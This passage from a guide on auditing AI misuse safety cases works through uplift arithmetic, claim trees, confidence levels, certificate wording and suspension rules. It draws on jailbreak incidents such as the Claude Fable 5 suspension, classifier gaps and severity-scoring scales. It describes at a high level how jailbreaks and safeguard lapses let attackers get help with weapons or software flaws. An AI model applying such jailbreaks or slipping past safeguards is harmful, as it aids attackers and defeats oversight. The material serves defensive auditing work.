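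added deaths = 50 ÷ (1 + e) − 10

If L is 5 added deaths a year, the claim holds only while evasion takes at least 2.33 days per assisted day. A red team can check whether evasion still takes that long, which gives the auditor something to measure in place of deaths from attacks that have not happened.

When evasion takes more than four days, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean that the safeguarded model saves lives. The auditor should treat any negative result as zero, because an attacker who found evasion that slow would stop using the model and work without it.

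The example also assumes that everyone persists for exactly 40 days. Suppose instead that half the attackers work for 20 days and half for 60, and that evading the safeguards takes 30 days of work on one universal jailbreak, after which getting help takes no extra time. The average attempt still lasts 40 days, and a 40-day attacker would have 10 days left after the jailbreak. The 20-day attackers don't have time for the jailbreak, so they work without AI and cause 2.5 expected deaths a year. The 60-day attackers get 30 days of assisted work and cause 18.75. The total is 21.25, so the model adds 11.25 deaths, more than twice the limit. The most persistent attackers account for most of the risk, and an auditor who looked only at the average time would miss this.

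### Why the trial is not enough by itself

The Active Site trial was consistent with AI multiplying novices' success by up to 2.62. In the example, a multiplier of 2.62 would raise expected deaths from 10 to 26.2 a year, an increase of 16.2. A developer therefore could not use this trial alone to show that it meets a limit of 5 added deaths a year.

Even the figure of 16.2 depends on several assumptions. One is that a ratio for three laboratory tasks applies to a whole attack, although AI may help more with planning or obtaining materials than with bench work. The others are that real attackers use AI no better than participants who had four hours of training, that the audited model is no more helpful than those of mid-2025, and that AI does not change how many people attempt an attack or how many die when one succeeds.

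If safeguards are given no credit, a trial would have to rule out a 50% increase in success to meet the limit. At the Active Site control group's success rate, this would take about 1,200 people in each group, compared with the 77 and 76 in that trial. Combining the evidence requires much less testing. If the bound of 2.62 holds for the unprotected model, safeguards that require 0.75 days of evasion per assisted day are enough to keep the added deaths at 5. The developer then depends on both results being right and on the assumptions that connect them to real attacks.

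### The claim tree

A safety case makes those connections explicit. Its top claim is the one the auditor will certify, here that the model does not add more than L to the yearly risk. The developer divides this into smaller claims, and divides those again until there is evidence for each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adds two useful elements, side-claims and defeaters. A side-claim is a reason the smaller claims are enough to prove the larger one, for example that they cover every type of attack. A defeater is a reason a claim may be false despite the evidence for it.

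The tree in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case has three main branches: only the tested pathway matters, the risk through that pathway stays below the limit, and the safeguards remain in place. Most of the detail is in the second branch. The table lists the tree's ten lowest-level claims that need outside evidence, with a way to challenge each.

| Claim | Evidence in the example case | How an auditor could attack it |
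|---|---|---|
| No other pathway can raise the risk above the limit | Experts' reading of ability tests | List pathways independently and add up the small ones |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Ask other experts to write requests without seeing the list |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | Same safeguards, but with more frequent repairs | Check whether attackers gain from more than three answers a day |
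| Red-team members are more able than novices | Hiring, pay and access; no shares in the developer | Compare them with the best novices, not the average |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Arguments that it has no motive or ability to do otherwise | Check whether arguments from 2025 fit the current model |
| Account bans cost attackers as much time as estimated | A separate red team; experts' allowance for illegal methods | Compare with the market price of stolen accounts |
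| The uplift model does not understate today's risk | Expert judgement | Vary each input |
| It does not understate the risk if safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations; expert judgement | Assume that a published jailbreak attracts more attackers |
| The developer will correct a rising risk in time | A written policy | Look at how long past repairs took |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Commitments; no outsider is likely to remove them | Ask what the developer would do if they cost it customers |

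Another claim is that the estimated risk is currently below the limit. Clymer and colleagues write that this follows from the definition of the threshold, but a definition cannot show that a particular estimate is low enough. The auditor should ask for the calculation and repeat it.

The evidence is weakest for the last two rows. A written policy shows what the developer intends, but the developer may later have strong reasons to do something else. Goemans and colleagues list the commercial pressure against withdrawing a model as a defeater in their template. Clymer and colleagues consider whether an outsider could remove the safeguards, but the developer is best able to weaken them.

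### How sure the auditor has to be

If any of the ten claims is false, the estimate of 2.5 added deaths may be wrong. In the worst case, the safeguards are useless and the model adds 40 deaths. An auditor who is 90% sure of the whole case, and assumes the worst if it is wrong, should therefore expect 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.25 added deaths. That is above the limit of 5, even though the developer's estimate is half the limit. To bring the expected number down to 5, the auditor has to be about 93.3% sure.

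That is hard to achieve with so many claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a seven-part fragment of the template by Goemans and colleagues, and found that being 95% sure of the fragment required being about 99.3% sure of each part. Being 93.3% sure of all ten claims in the table also requires being about 99.3% sure of each, and no honest auditor could be that sure of a claim supported only by expert judgement.

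Barrett and colleagues combined the confidence levels in two ways. First, they multiplied them, which is valid only if the claims fail independently. Second, they added up the doubts. If an auditor has a 1% doubt about each of ten claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, however the errors are related. In an illustrative example, they gave three main claims confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for doubts about the links between them. Multiplying gave 20% confidence, and adding the doubts gave 0%.

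The arithmetic overstates the problem, because a false claim does not always make the risk unacceptable. If the red team's requests were slightly unrepresentative, evasion might take 2.7 days instead of 3, and the model would still pass. The auditor should therefore work out how wrong each claim would have to be to push the risk above L, and concentrate on the claims with little room for error. A developer can also support one claim with several kinds of evidence, so that the case still holds if one of them fails. This works only if the kinds of evidence are independent.

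Some researchers would leave out the numbers. Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal threshold because they thought a numerical one would imply a rigour nobody could yet achieve. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that developers can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they believe an uncertain model is usually better than none. The worked example partly supports them, because few people would guess without numbers that the claim fails when evasion drops from three days to two.

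### Attacking the case

Because the developer wants the safety case to succeed, the auditor should begin by trying to refute it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The same method of review applies equally well to misuse, though it is a different danger. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four months of one person's time in total.

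Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that the first opinion voiced would not influence the rest. The team then drew up its own list of ways the model could cause harm and compared it with the developer's. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every step, and criticised each other's work.

The team also looked for counter-examples. Google DeepMind's safety case depended on the premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty software. The software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, and nobody had hidden anything. One such counter-example is enough to refute a premise about what severe harm requires. In a safety case about misuse, the auditor could test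 the premise that no novice can succeed in less than two weeks. A single novice who completed the equivalent safe task in three days with an AI agent would refute it.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, each the best argument they could make against part of the developer's case. A counter-case for the worked example might start from a universal jailbreak on sale at a low price. Buyers would face almost no delay, and the added deaths would approach 40 a year. The developer would then have to show that it detects and blocks such a jailbreak before many buyers can use it, which is harder than showing that most testers failed.

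Missing pathways are particularly hard to rule out. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. Several small pathways can also exceed the limit together. In the example, the tested pathway adds 2.5 deaths. If two others added 2 each, the developer could truthfully claim that neither alone raises the risk above the limit of 5, but the total would be 6.5. The auditor should require at least a rough estimate for every pathway that the developer has set aside.

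### Assumptions that several claims share

Some assumptions support more than one branch of the tree, so one mistake can invalidate several claims. For example, Clymer and colleagues use their limit of three useful answers a day both to justify the frequent repairs in the red-team test and to convert evasion time into delay. If an attacker's AI agent could use more answers than that, both steps would fail.

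They also assume that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. But a model could also make more people try, or make each successful attack deadlier. In the worked example, a 20% increase in either the number of attempts or the deaths per successful attack would raise the expected deaths from 12.5 to 15 and use up the margin. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports AI's effects on the volume and targets of attacks separately from its effect on their success. An auditor could ask for the same separation in a biological case.

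Attempts are also assumed to be independent and to arrive at a steady rate. A published jailbreak violates both assumptions, since it helps all attackers at once and may encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. Clymer and colleagues used example inputs to simulate a sudden universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold. Their simulation kept the number and timing of attempts unchanged, so a rush of new attackers would shorten that time.

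### How much depends on expert guesses

Six of the ten claims in the table depend at least partly on expert judgement. If the same few experts supply all six judgements, the same mistake may affect all of them. The auditor can find out which judgements most affect the result by changing one input at a time. The next table shows the results for the worked example, assuming three days of evasion per assisted day unless stated otherwise.

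| Change | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 25 | 5 |
| Evasion takes 2 days instead of 3 | 6.7 |
| Daily chance without AI is 0.0005% instead of 0.001% | 7.5 |
| Daily chance with the unprotected model is 0.01% instead of 0.005% | 15 |
| 10,000 deaths per success instead of 1,000 | 25 |

The fourth row shows that if novices are worse at the task than the experts thought, and nothing else changes, the model adds more deaths, because more of each attacker's success is due to AI. Assuming that novices are highly capable therefore makes the model look safer, even though an expert may believe it is the cautious choice.

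Experts do make this kind of mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of the Active Site trial. The table gives each group's median prediction of how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

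| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents thought the tasks were easier than they were and expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the actual rates. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure used. The virologists' two medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply that AI doubles it. The trial's ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were closer on this measure. An auditor should ask both forecasters and specialists, because one survey is not enough to conclude that forecasters are better.

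Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If experts disagreed that much about the number of attempts in an uplift model, the quality of the other inputs would hardly matter.

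After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the information produced consensus. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group. The auditor should collect each expert's estimates privately before sharing any, and keep the originals even if the expert later changes them.

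Respondents also imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The uplift model would multiply novices' attacks by five, which is consistent with that estimate if novices account for about a third of the original 0.3%, and accidents and skilled groups account for the rest. An auditor should therefore apply a trial's ratio only to the kind of attacker its participants represent, as the worked example does.

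Developers can represent disagreement among experts better with ranges than with a single best guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes dividing an attack into tactics, asking experts for a range for each quantity, and combining the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the total risk, and the auditor can compare the upper end of the results with L. This is more sensible than setting every input to its worst value, which Clymer and colleagues warn could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. But the simulation cannot reveal an error that all the experts share.

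Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest replacing the human panel with a group of AI models that exchange estimates and revise them, so that others can repeat the exercise. Repeating it would show whether the method gives consistent results, but those results could still be wrong. An auditor would also need to consider whether a developer's own model should be judging the safety of that developer's product. A better check is to compare the estimates with records. If the experts assumed 25 serious attempts a year and the developer's monitoring team has already referred 40 to the police, the experts should revise their estimate before the auditor certifies anything.

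### Cases that reassure

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it about a year earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, lists the main errors in the safety case. The contractor wrote that a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but there was none. It wrote that crews used a hot-air pipe there only when starting the engines, but they routinely used it in flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one per million flying hours, but maintenance records showed that leaks were far more common.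 It also left 40% of the hazards open. Everybody involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Each of these errors could occur in a safety case about AI misuse. A developer might list a classifier that does not run on one of its routes of access, or describe how customers used the product a year ago. It might also rely on an expert's estimate of how rare jailbreaks are, even though its own staff fix one every two weeks. An auditor can catch these errors by testing the live service and talking to the people who run it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalled that the engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing its safety case and that few knew it existed. He also said that auditors of military safety cases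 tended to check the process rather than the substance.

Safety engineers have similar worries about AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Much work on AI safety cases instead begins with a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Developers who do this may never ask whether they could have removed the danger earlier, for example by leaving certain biological data out of training. Feakins and colleagues also find that researchers sometimes cite evidence for a claim without explaining why it supports the claim.

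This criticism partly applies to the misuse case of Clymer and colleagues, which takes the model's dangerous abilities as given and mentions removing training data only as an alternative in an appendix. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Google DeepMind's case, arguing that tests of a product can't justify a high-stakes release without evidence about the organisation that made it. An auditor should therefore ask for the developer's record of hazards, the decisions it made about each during training, and the names of those who accepted the remaining risk. These records can't replace the red team, because even a careful developer can produce a model that is easy to jailbreak.

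Other critics object to safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly. In established practice, engineers collect evidence from the start of development and keep revising the case until the system goes out of service. Clymer and colleagues also require testing to continue after release, so the objection that developers can stop testing does not apply to their method.

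Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weaker than their long use suggests. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases' effectiveness as a tool of regulatory oversight. Supporters rely more on the value of making the argument visible. Goemans and colleagues expect even an imperfect case to make reasoning more rigorous and show exactly where people disagree. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the misuse case as one of several approaches, which also include arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities and strengthening society's defences against attack.

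Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when used properly, and proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He wanted the people responsible for a system to write its case, briefly and in plain language. For AI, that means the developer's engineers should write the case and the auditor should look for flaws in it.

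The auditor should also keep a list of every defeater anyone raises, including those the developer rejects. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording why a reviewer dismissed each one, so that others can check the reasoning. The auditor should not sign while any defeater that could push the risk above L is unresolved.

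## Wording the opinion, and suspending it when things change

After the auditor attacks the safety case, it has to state a conclusion that buyers and regulators can act on. Financial auditors choose from four conclusions. A clean opinion means the accounts give a fair picture. A qualified opinion means they do, apart from one stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are seriously misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence declines to give an opinion and explains why. The wording hardly varies between audits, so readers notice when it changes.

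### Adapting the four opinions

Financial auditors give a qualified opinion when they can confine a problem to one part of the accounts. If an auditor cannot count the stock in one warehouse, readers know roughly how large the error could be. Misuse risk is harder to confine because attackers look for the part that nobody checked. If the auditor tested the public app but not the API, attackers can use the API, and most of the risk may be there. A misuse auditor should therefore give a qualified opinion only if it can put an upper bound on the risk from the untested part, and the total risk including that bound stays below the limit.

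The table applies the four opinions to the worked example, in which the limit L is 5 added deaths a year.

| Opinion | When the auditor should give it | Example (added deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The top of the auditor's range is below L, and no open objection could push it above | Best estimate 2.5, range 1 to 4.5 |
| Qualified | The same is true after adding an upper bound for one stated part that the auditor could not test | Range 1 to 3.5, plus at most 1 from an untested route |
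| Adverse | The best estimate is above L, or one of the claim's assumptions is false | Best estimate 6.7, because evasion takes two days per assisted day instead of three |
| No opinion | The best estimate is below L but the top of the range is above it, or the auditor lacked essential evidence | Best estimate 2.5, range 0.2 to 16 |

A developer that expects an adverse opinion might withhold evidence, hoping to get no opinion instead. But the auditor treats an unexamined safeguard as useless, so the estimate of remaining risk rises and the opinion will probably be adverse anyway.

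Model A could not get a clean opinion on the evidence in its coverage statement. Testers found two broad attacks in 2,400 hours, the auditor tested the repaired version for only 200 hours, and nobody tried languages other than English. A qualified opinion is not justified either, because anyone can translate a prompt into an untested language for free. The auditor should give no opinion until it has tested more. If testers could still find one broad attack per 1,200 hours, they would need about 3,600 hours to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they searched for that long, included other languages, and found nothing, that would be reasonable evidence that the repair worked.

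### Agreeing with a conclusion but rejecting its support

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods in use would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

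Their subject was misalignment, but a misuse auditor could easily reach the same position. It might agree that a model adds few deaths but attribute this to the model's poor knowledge of biology instead of its classifiers. This matters because an opinion that depends on good classifiers could survive a modest improvement in the model, whereas one that depends on poor knowledge becomes worthless when the developer releases a more knowledgeable version. The auditor should therefore name the parts of the safety case it relied on and the parts it rejected. If it doubts that its methods would have detected a higher risk, it should give no opinion and publish its best guess separately.

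Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. Even an unused veto is a problem for certification, because readers cannot tell how many unfavourable opinions a developer has blocked. The contract should let the developer redact dangerous details and trade secrets, but not block publication of the auditor's conclusion.

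METR had much more access for a later project on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A misuse auditor should publish a similar list, since readers need to know how much of the opinion they must take on trust.

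A misuse auditor should also give separate opinions on whether the risk is below L and whether the developer followed its own rules, because the answers can differ and a single verdict would hide that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

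### A model certificate

If the auditor completes the extra testing of Model A and finds no further broad attack, it could issue the following certificate. All the figures in it are invented.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Help that people get from Model A between 1 January and 30 June 2027 will add fewer than 5 expected deaths a year from biological attacks, compared with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. |
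| System | Version 3, through the public app and the API, with the safeguards and settings in the annex. |
| Attackers | Individuals with at most an undergraduate degree in biology and less than $30,000, however good they are at jailbreaking, including those who use jailbreaks that other people have found or sold. |
| Criterion | The developer chose the limit of 5 and published it on 1 September 2026, before testing began. The auditor expresses no view on whether society should accept it. |
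| Confidence | The auditor's best estimate is 2.5 added deaths a year. It is 95% confident that the figure is below 5. |
| Basis | Access at AAL-2; 6,000 hours of red-team work; one uplift trial. The number of attempts and the deaths per successful attack are expert judgements. |
| Exclusions | Specialists, organised groups, states, anyone with stolen weights, and every kind of harm except biological attacks. |
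| Redactions | The developer removed working jailbreaks and biological details from the public report. The opinion depends on some of this material, which the auditor lists by topic. |
| Conditions | The safeguards run on every route of access. The developer fixes any published universal jailbreak within 72 hours and reports the events in the annex within 24 hours. In monthly tests, evasion takes at least 2.33 days per assisted day. |
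| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or the release of version 4 if that comes first. The auditor may suspend or withdraw the opinion earlier. |

The stated confidence lets readers check that the auditor has allowed for being wrong. If the safeguards were useless, Model A would add 40 deaths a year. If the auditor assigns its whole 5% doubt to that worst case, the average is:

0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 4.4 added deaths a year

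That is still below the limit, which it would not be at 90% confidence.

The row on the criterion keeps the auditor from endorsing a limit that the developer chose. If a public body had set the limit, the auditor could name that body, and the certificate would carry more weight. The exclusions are in the certificate itself because a hurried reader may not open the annex. For the same reason, the developer should not be allowed to advertise the model as "certified" without stating in the same place which harm and attackers the certificate covers and when it expires.

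### Whether to publish findings only

Critics can object that people will take any certificate to mean that the model is safe, however carefully the auditor words it, so auditors should publish their findings and let readers judge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related case about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

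Cotra gives three reasons for evaluators to publish details as well as a verdict. Companies could learn how their competitors handle the same problem, which they seldom tell each other in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set standards. Other experts could also check the evaluators' work, which might otherwise be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing.

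The last reason also applies to misuse. A reader who sees that two testers broke a model's safeguards after 70 and 110 hours can disagree with an auditor who calls this strong protection. But misuse auditors can publish less of their evidence than most scientists can, since a working jailbreak or a graded list of steps towards a weapon would help attackers. Someone with access to that material has to judge it for everyone else.

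Misuse claims can also be more precise than the claims Cotra criticises. A red team can measure how long it takes to evade safeguards, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A bank or a health ministry has to decide whether to use a product even if the auditor refuses to give a verdict, and it will then probably rely on the developer's own summary.

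The objection is strongest where the evidence is poor. An auditor that certifies a model on the basis of a small uplift trial and a few experts' guesses gives readers more confidence than it has. In such cases it should publish its findings and give no opinion. It should also publish its findings with every clean opinion, at least in the redacted form that Illinois will require for its audits. Buyers would then have no reason to treat "no opinion" as unusual or shameful, and auditors could give that result more easily.

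### What keeps an opinion valid

Financial auditors mostly give opinions on a year that has ended. If a US auditor learns after signing that the accounts were already wrong, it must act to stop people relying on its report, but it generally has no such duty for later events. A misuse auditor needs a duty that covers later events too, because its opinion applies to the coming months, when attackers will keep looking for new jailbreaks.

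Clymer and colleagues treat a safety case as continuing work instead of a one-time certification, and they have the red team keep testing for as long as the model is in use. For Model A, the auditor would compare each month's results with the required 2.33 days of evasion.

The opinion must also cover only what the auditor examined. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote separate reviews of the versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 and explained how they differed. It also promised to update its review if changes to the public version affected its opinion. A misuse auditor needs to do the same for the model's safeguards, whose settings can change more often than a report does.

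Reporting duties only help if the developer notices the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse on a route that a tester of the public product would never have used. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, describes what appears to be the same lapse as an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company did not notice at the time. If it is the same lapse, an average of about 400,000 chats a day went unfiltered. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

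The contractors may all have been trustworthy, so the lapse does not show that anybody got help with a weapon. But a certificate that required classifiers on every route would have been invalid for most of a year while the developer kept reporting no problems. The auditor should therefore run its own checks. Each day, a program could send a test request through every route, using a harmless request that the classifiers are set to block. If any route returned an answer, the auditor would learn of the lapse within 24 hours.

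The developer should report whatever such checks cannot detect, including stolen weights, jailbreaks that people report privately, planned changes to a classifier, and users it has referred to the police. Once a month, it should send the auditor its figures for account bans and the time each repair took.

### How quickly the developer must respond

A jailbreak does most harm between its discovery and its repair. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to respond, and use a simulation to test whether that is quick enough. In the simulation, novices start attacks at random times. On a chosen day, somebody releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working. Anyone in the middle of an attack keeps their progress and from then on advances as fast as they would with an unprotected model. The simulation estimates the number of successful attacks each day, averaged over many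 runs.

Before the jailbreak, the risk settles at a steady level. Afterwards, it rises gradually to a higher level, because attackers need time to use the extra help. With the example inputs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards fail. A developer that responds within a month therefore has at least two months before the crossing to repair the safeguards, and if it cannot repair them in that time, it can restrict access to the model.

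The three months depend heavily on the inputs. In the worked example from the safety case, 25 people a year each work for 40 days. If each attack succeeds or fails on its last day, the expected deaths a year, d days after the safeguards fail, are:

12.5 + 0.94 × d, for up to 40 days

The limit of 5 added deaths, plus the 10 that would happen without AI, makes a total of 15. The risk passes that total in less than three days. An auditor who accepted a one-month response because it was fast enough in someone else's simulation would be badly wrong here.

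Risk can briefly exceed the limit without making the claim false, because the claim covers the total effect of six months of help. At 5 deaths a year, the limit for six months is 2.5 deaths. Model A should account for 1.25 of these in normal operation, which leaves 1.25 for safeguard failures. Each day without working safeguards adds about 0.1 deaths, so the remaining allowance covers 12 days. That is enough for four complete failures if the developer repairs each within 72 hours, but not for a single failure lasting a month.

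Even 12 days may be optimistic. If news of the jailbreak tripled the number of attackers, the reserve would last just over three days. People can also save the model's answers and use them after the developer fixes the jailbreak. The auditor should therefore count the help attackers get from the moment the jailbreak becomes available, including help they get while the developer is still noticing it, reproducing it and agreeing on what to do.

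Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before launch. An auditor could test this by giving one of the developer's staff a harmless but realistic jailbreak without warning and timing the repair. If the repair takes five days, the auditor should not accept a promise to make repairs within 72 hours.

Some attacks happen too fast for any repair to stop them. An AI agent that breaks into a company network in an afternoon will have finished before anyone reads the alert. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem. When certifying that a model is safe from them, an auditor should give no credit for later repairs, and should ask whether the safeguards can stop the attack while it is under way or whether the developer should offer the abilities it requires only to vetted users.

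### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government, a developer and outside researchers had to respond to a jailbreak without having agreed on any of this in advance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to CNAS, US officials received reports within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Amazon's jailbreak got the model to identify software flaws.

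Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak or disable access. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those living in the United States. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then cut off all public access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier in place.

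The two sides never agreed in public on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", and complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both can be true, because a credible researcher can report a narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak can also be dangerous if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's finding that several weaker models could do the same is good evidence that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the government did not publish evidence that outsiders could use to check either position.

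The government's remedy also suited the danger poorly. A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and the shutdown took the model away from defenders who were using it to repair software. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants and testing it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. A certificate could require the developer to take part. An auditor who already had access to the model could probably have reproduced the Amazon technique within a day or two and given both sides the same written evidence.

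### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Ease of weaponization depends on how much work and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can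 obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however widely people share it. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which evaluators may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from arguing a score down afterwards, but the developer could still score the axes too low in the first place, so for a certificate the auditor should do the scoring.

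CNAS also proposes four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's but are not the same.

| What the evaluator asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many requests or tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
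| How easily can attackers get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition. AISI found a jailbreak for single answers from Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to tasks with several steps, and an evaluator using Anthropic's axes would have no obvious place to record that difference. CNAS's proposal also covers every kind of harm, while Anthropic's covers only cyberattacks. But CNAS does not combine its axes into a level, so two officials could describe a jailbreak the same way and still disagree about whether it was an emergency. An auditor could use Anthropic's levels, record depth separately, and raise the level when a jailbreak works throughout a long task.

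An auditor would have to change the baseline of Anthropic's scale, which compares a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of scoring, including other AI models. If weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers demonstrated, their jailbreak would score zero. Model A's certificate instead compares the risk with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Against that baseline, a jailbreak could add considerable risk even if three rival products now offer the same help. The auditor should score each jailbreak twice, using the certificate's baseline to decide whether the opinion still holds and the current baseline to advise on how urgent a repair is.

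A jailbreak's score can also change when the jailbreak itself doesn't. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score as soon as someone posts it. The auditor should rescore every open jailbreak after a leak.

### When to review, suspend or withdraw

The auditor can attach an action to each level before it signs, so that nobody has to negotiate during an emergency. In a review, the opinion remains in force while the auditor investigates. In a suspension, people should stop relying on the opinion until further notice, and a withdrawal ends it for good. The levels below use the certificate's baseline. Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks, so the auditor would need to adapt it before using it for biological misuse.

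| Action | Triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A jailbreak at CJS-1 or CJS-2; a new automated attack tool; a planned change to the safeguards; a police referral that suggests more attempts than the experts assumed | The auditor decides within 14 days |
| Suspension | A jailbreak at CJS-3 or CJS-4; a published universal jailbreak still working after 72 hours; evasion below 2.33 days per assisted day; safeguards off on any route; a missed report | The auditor announces it within 24 hours of confirming the trigger |
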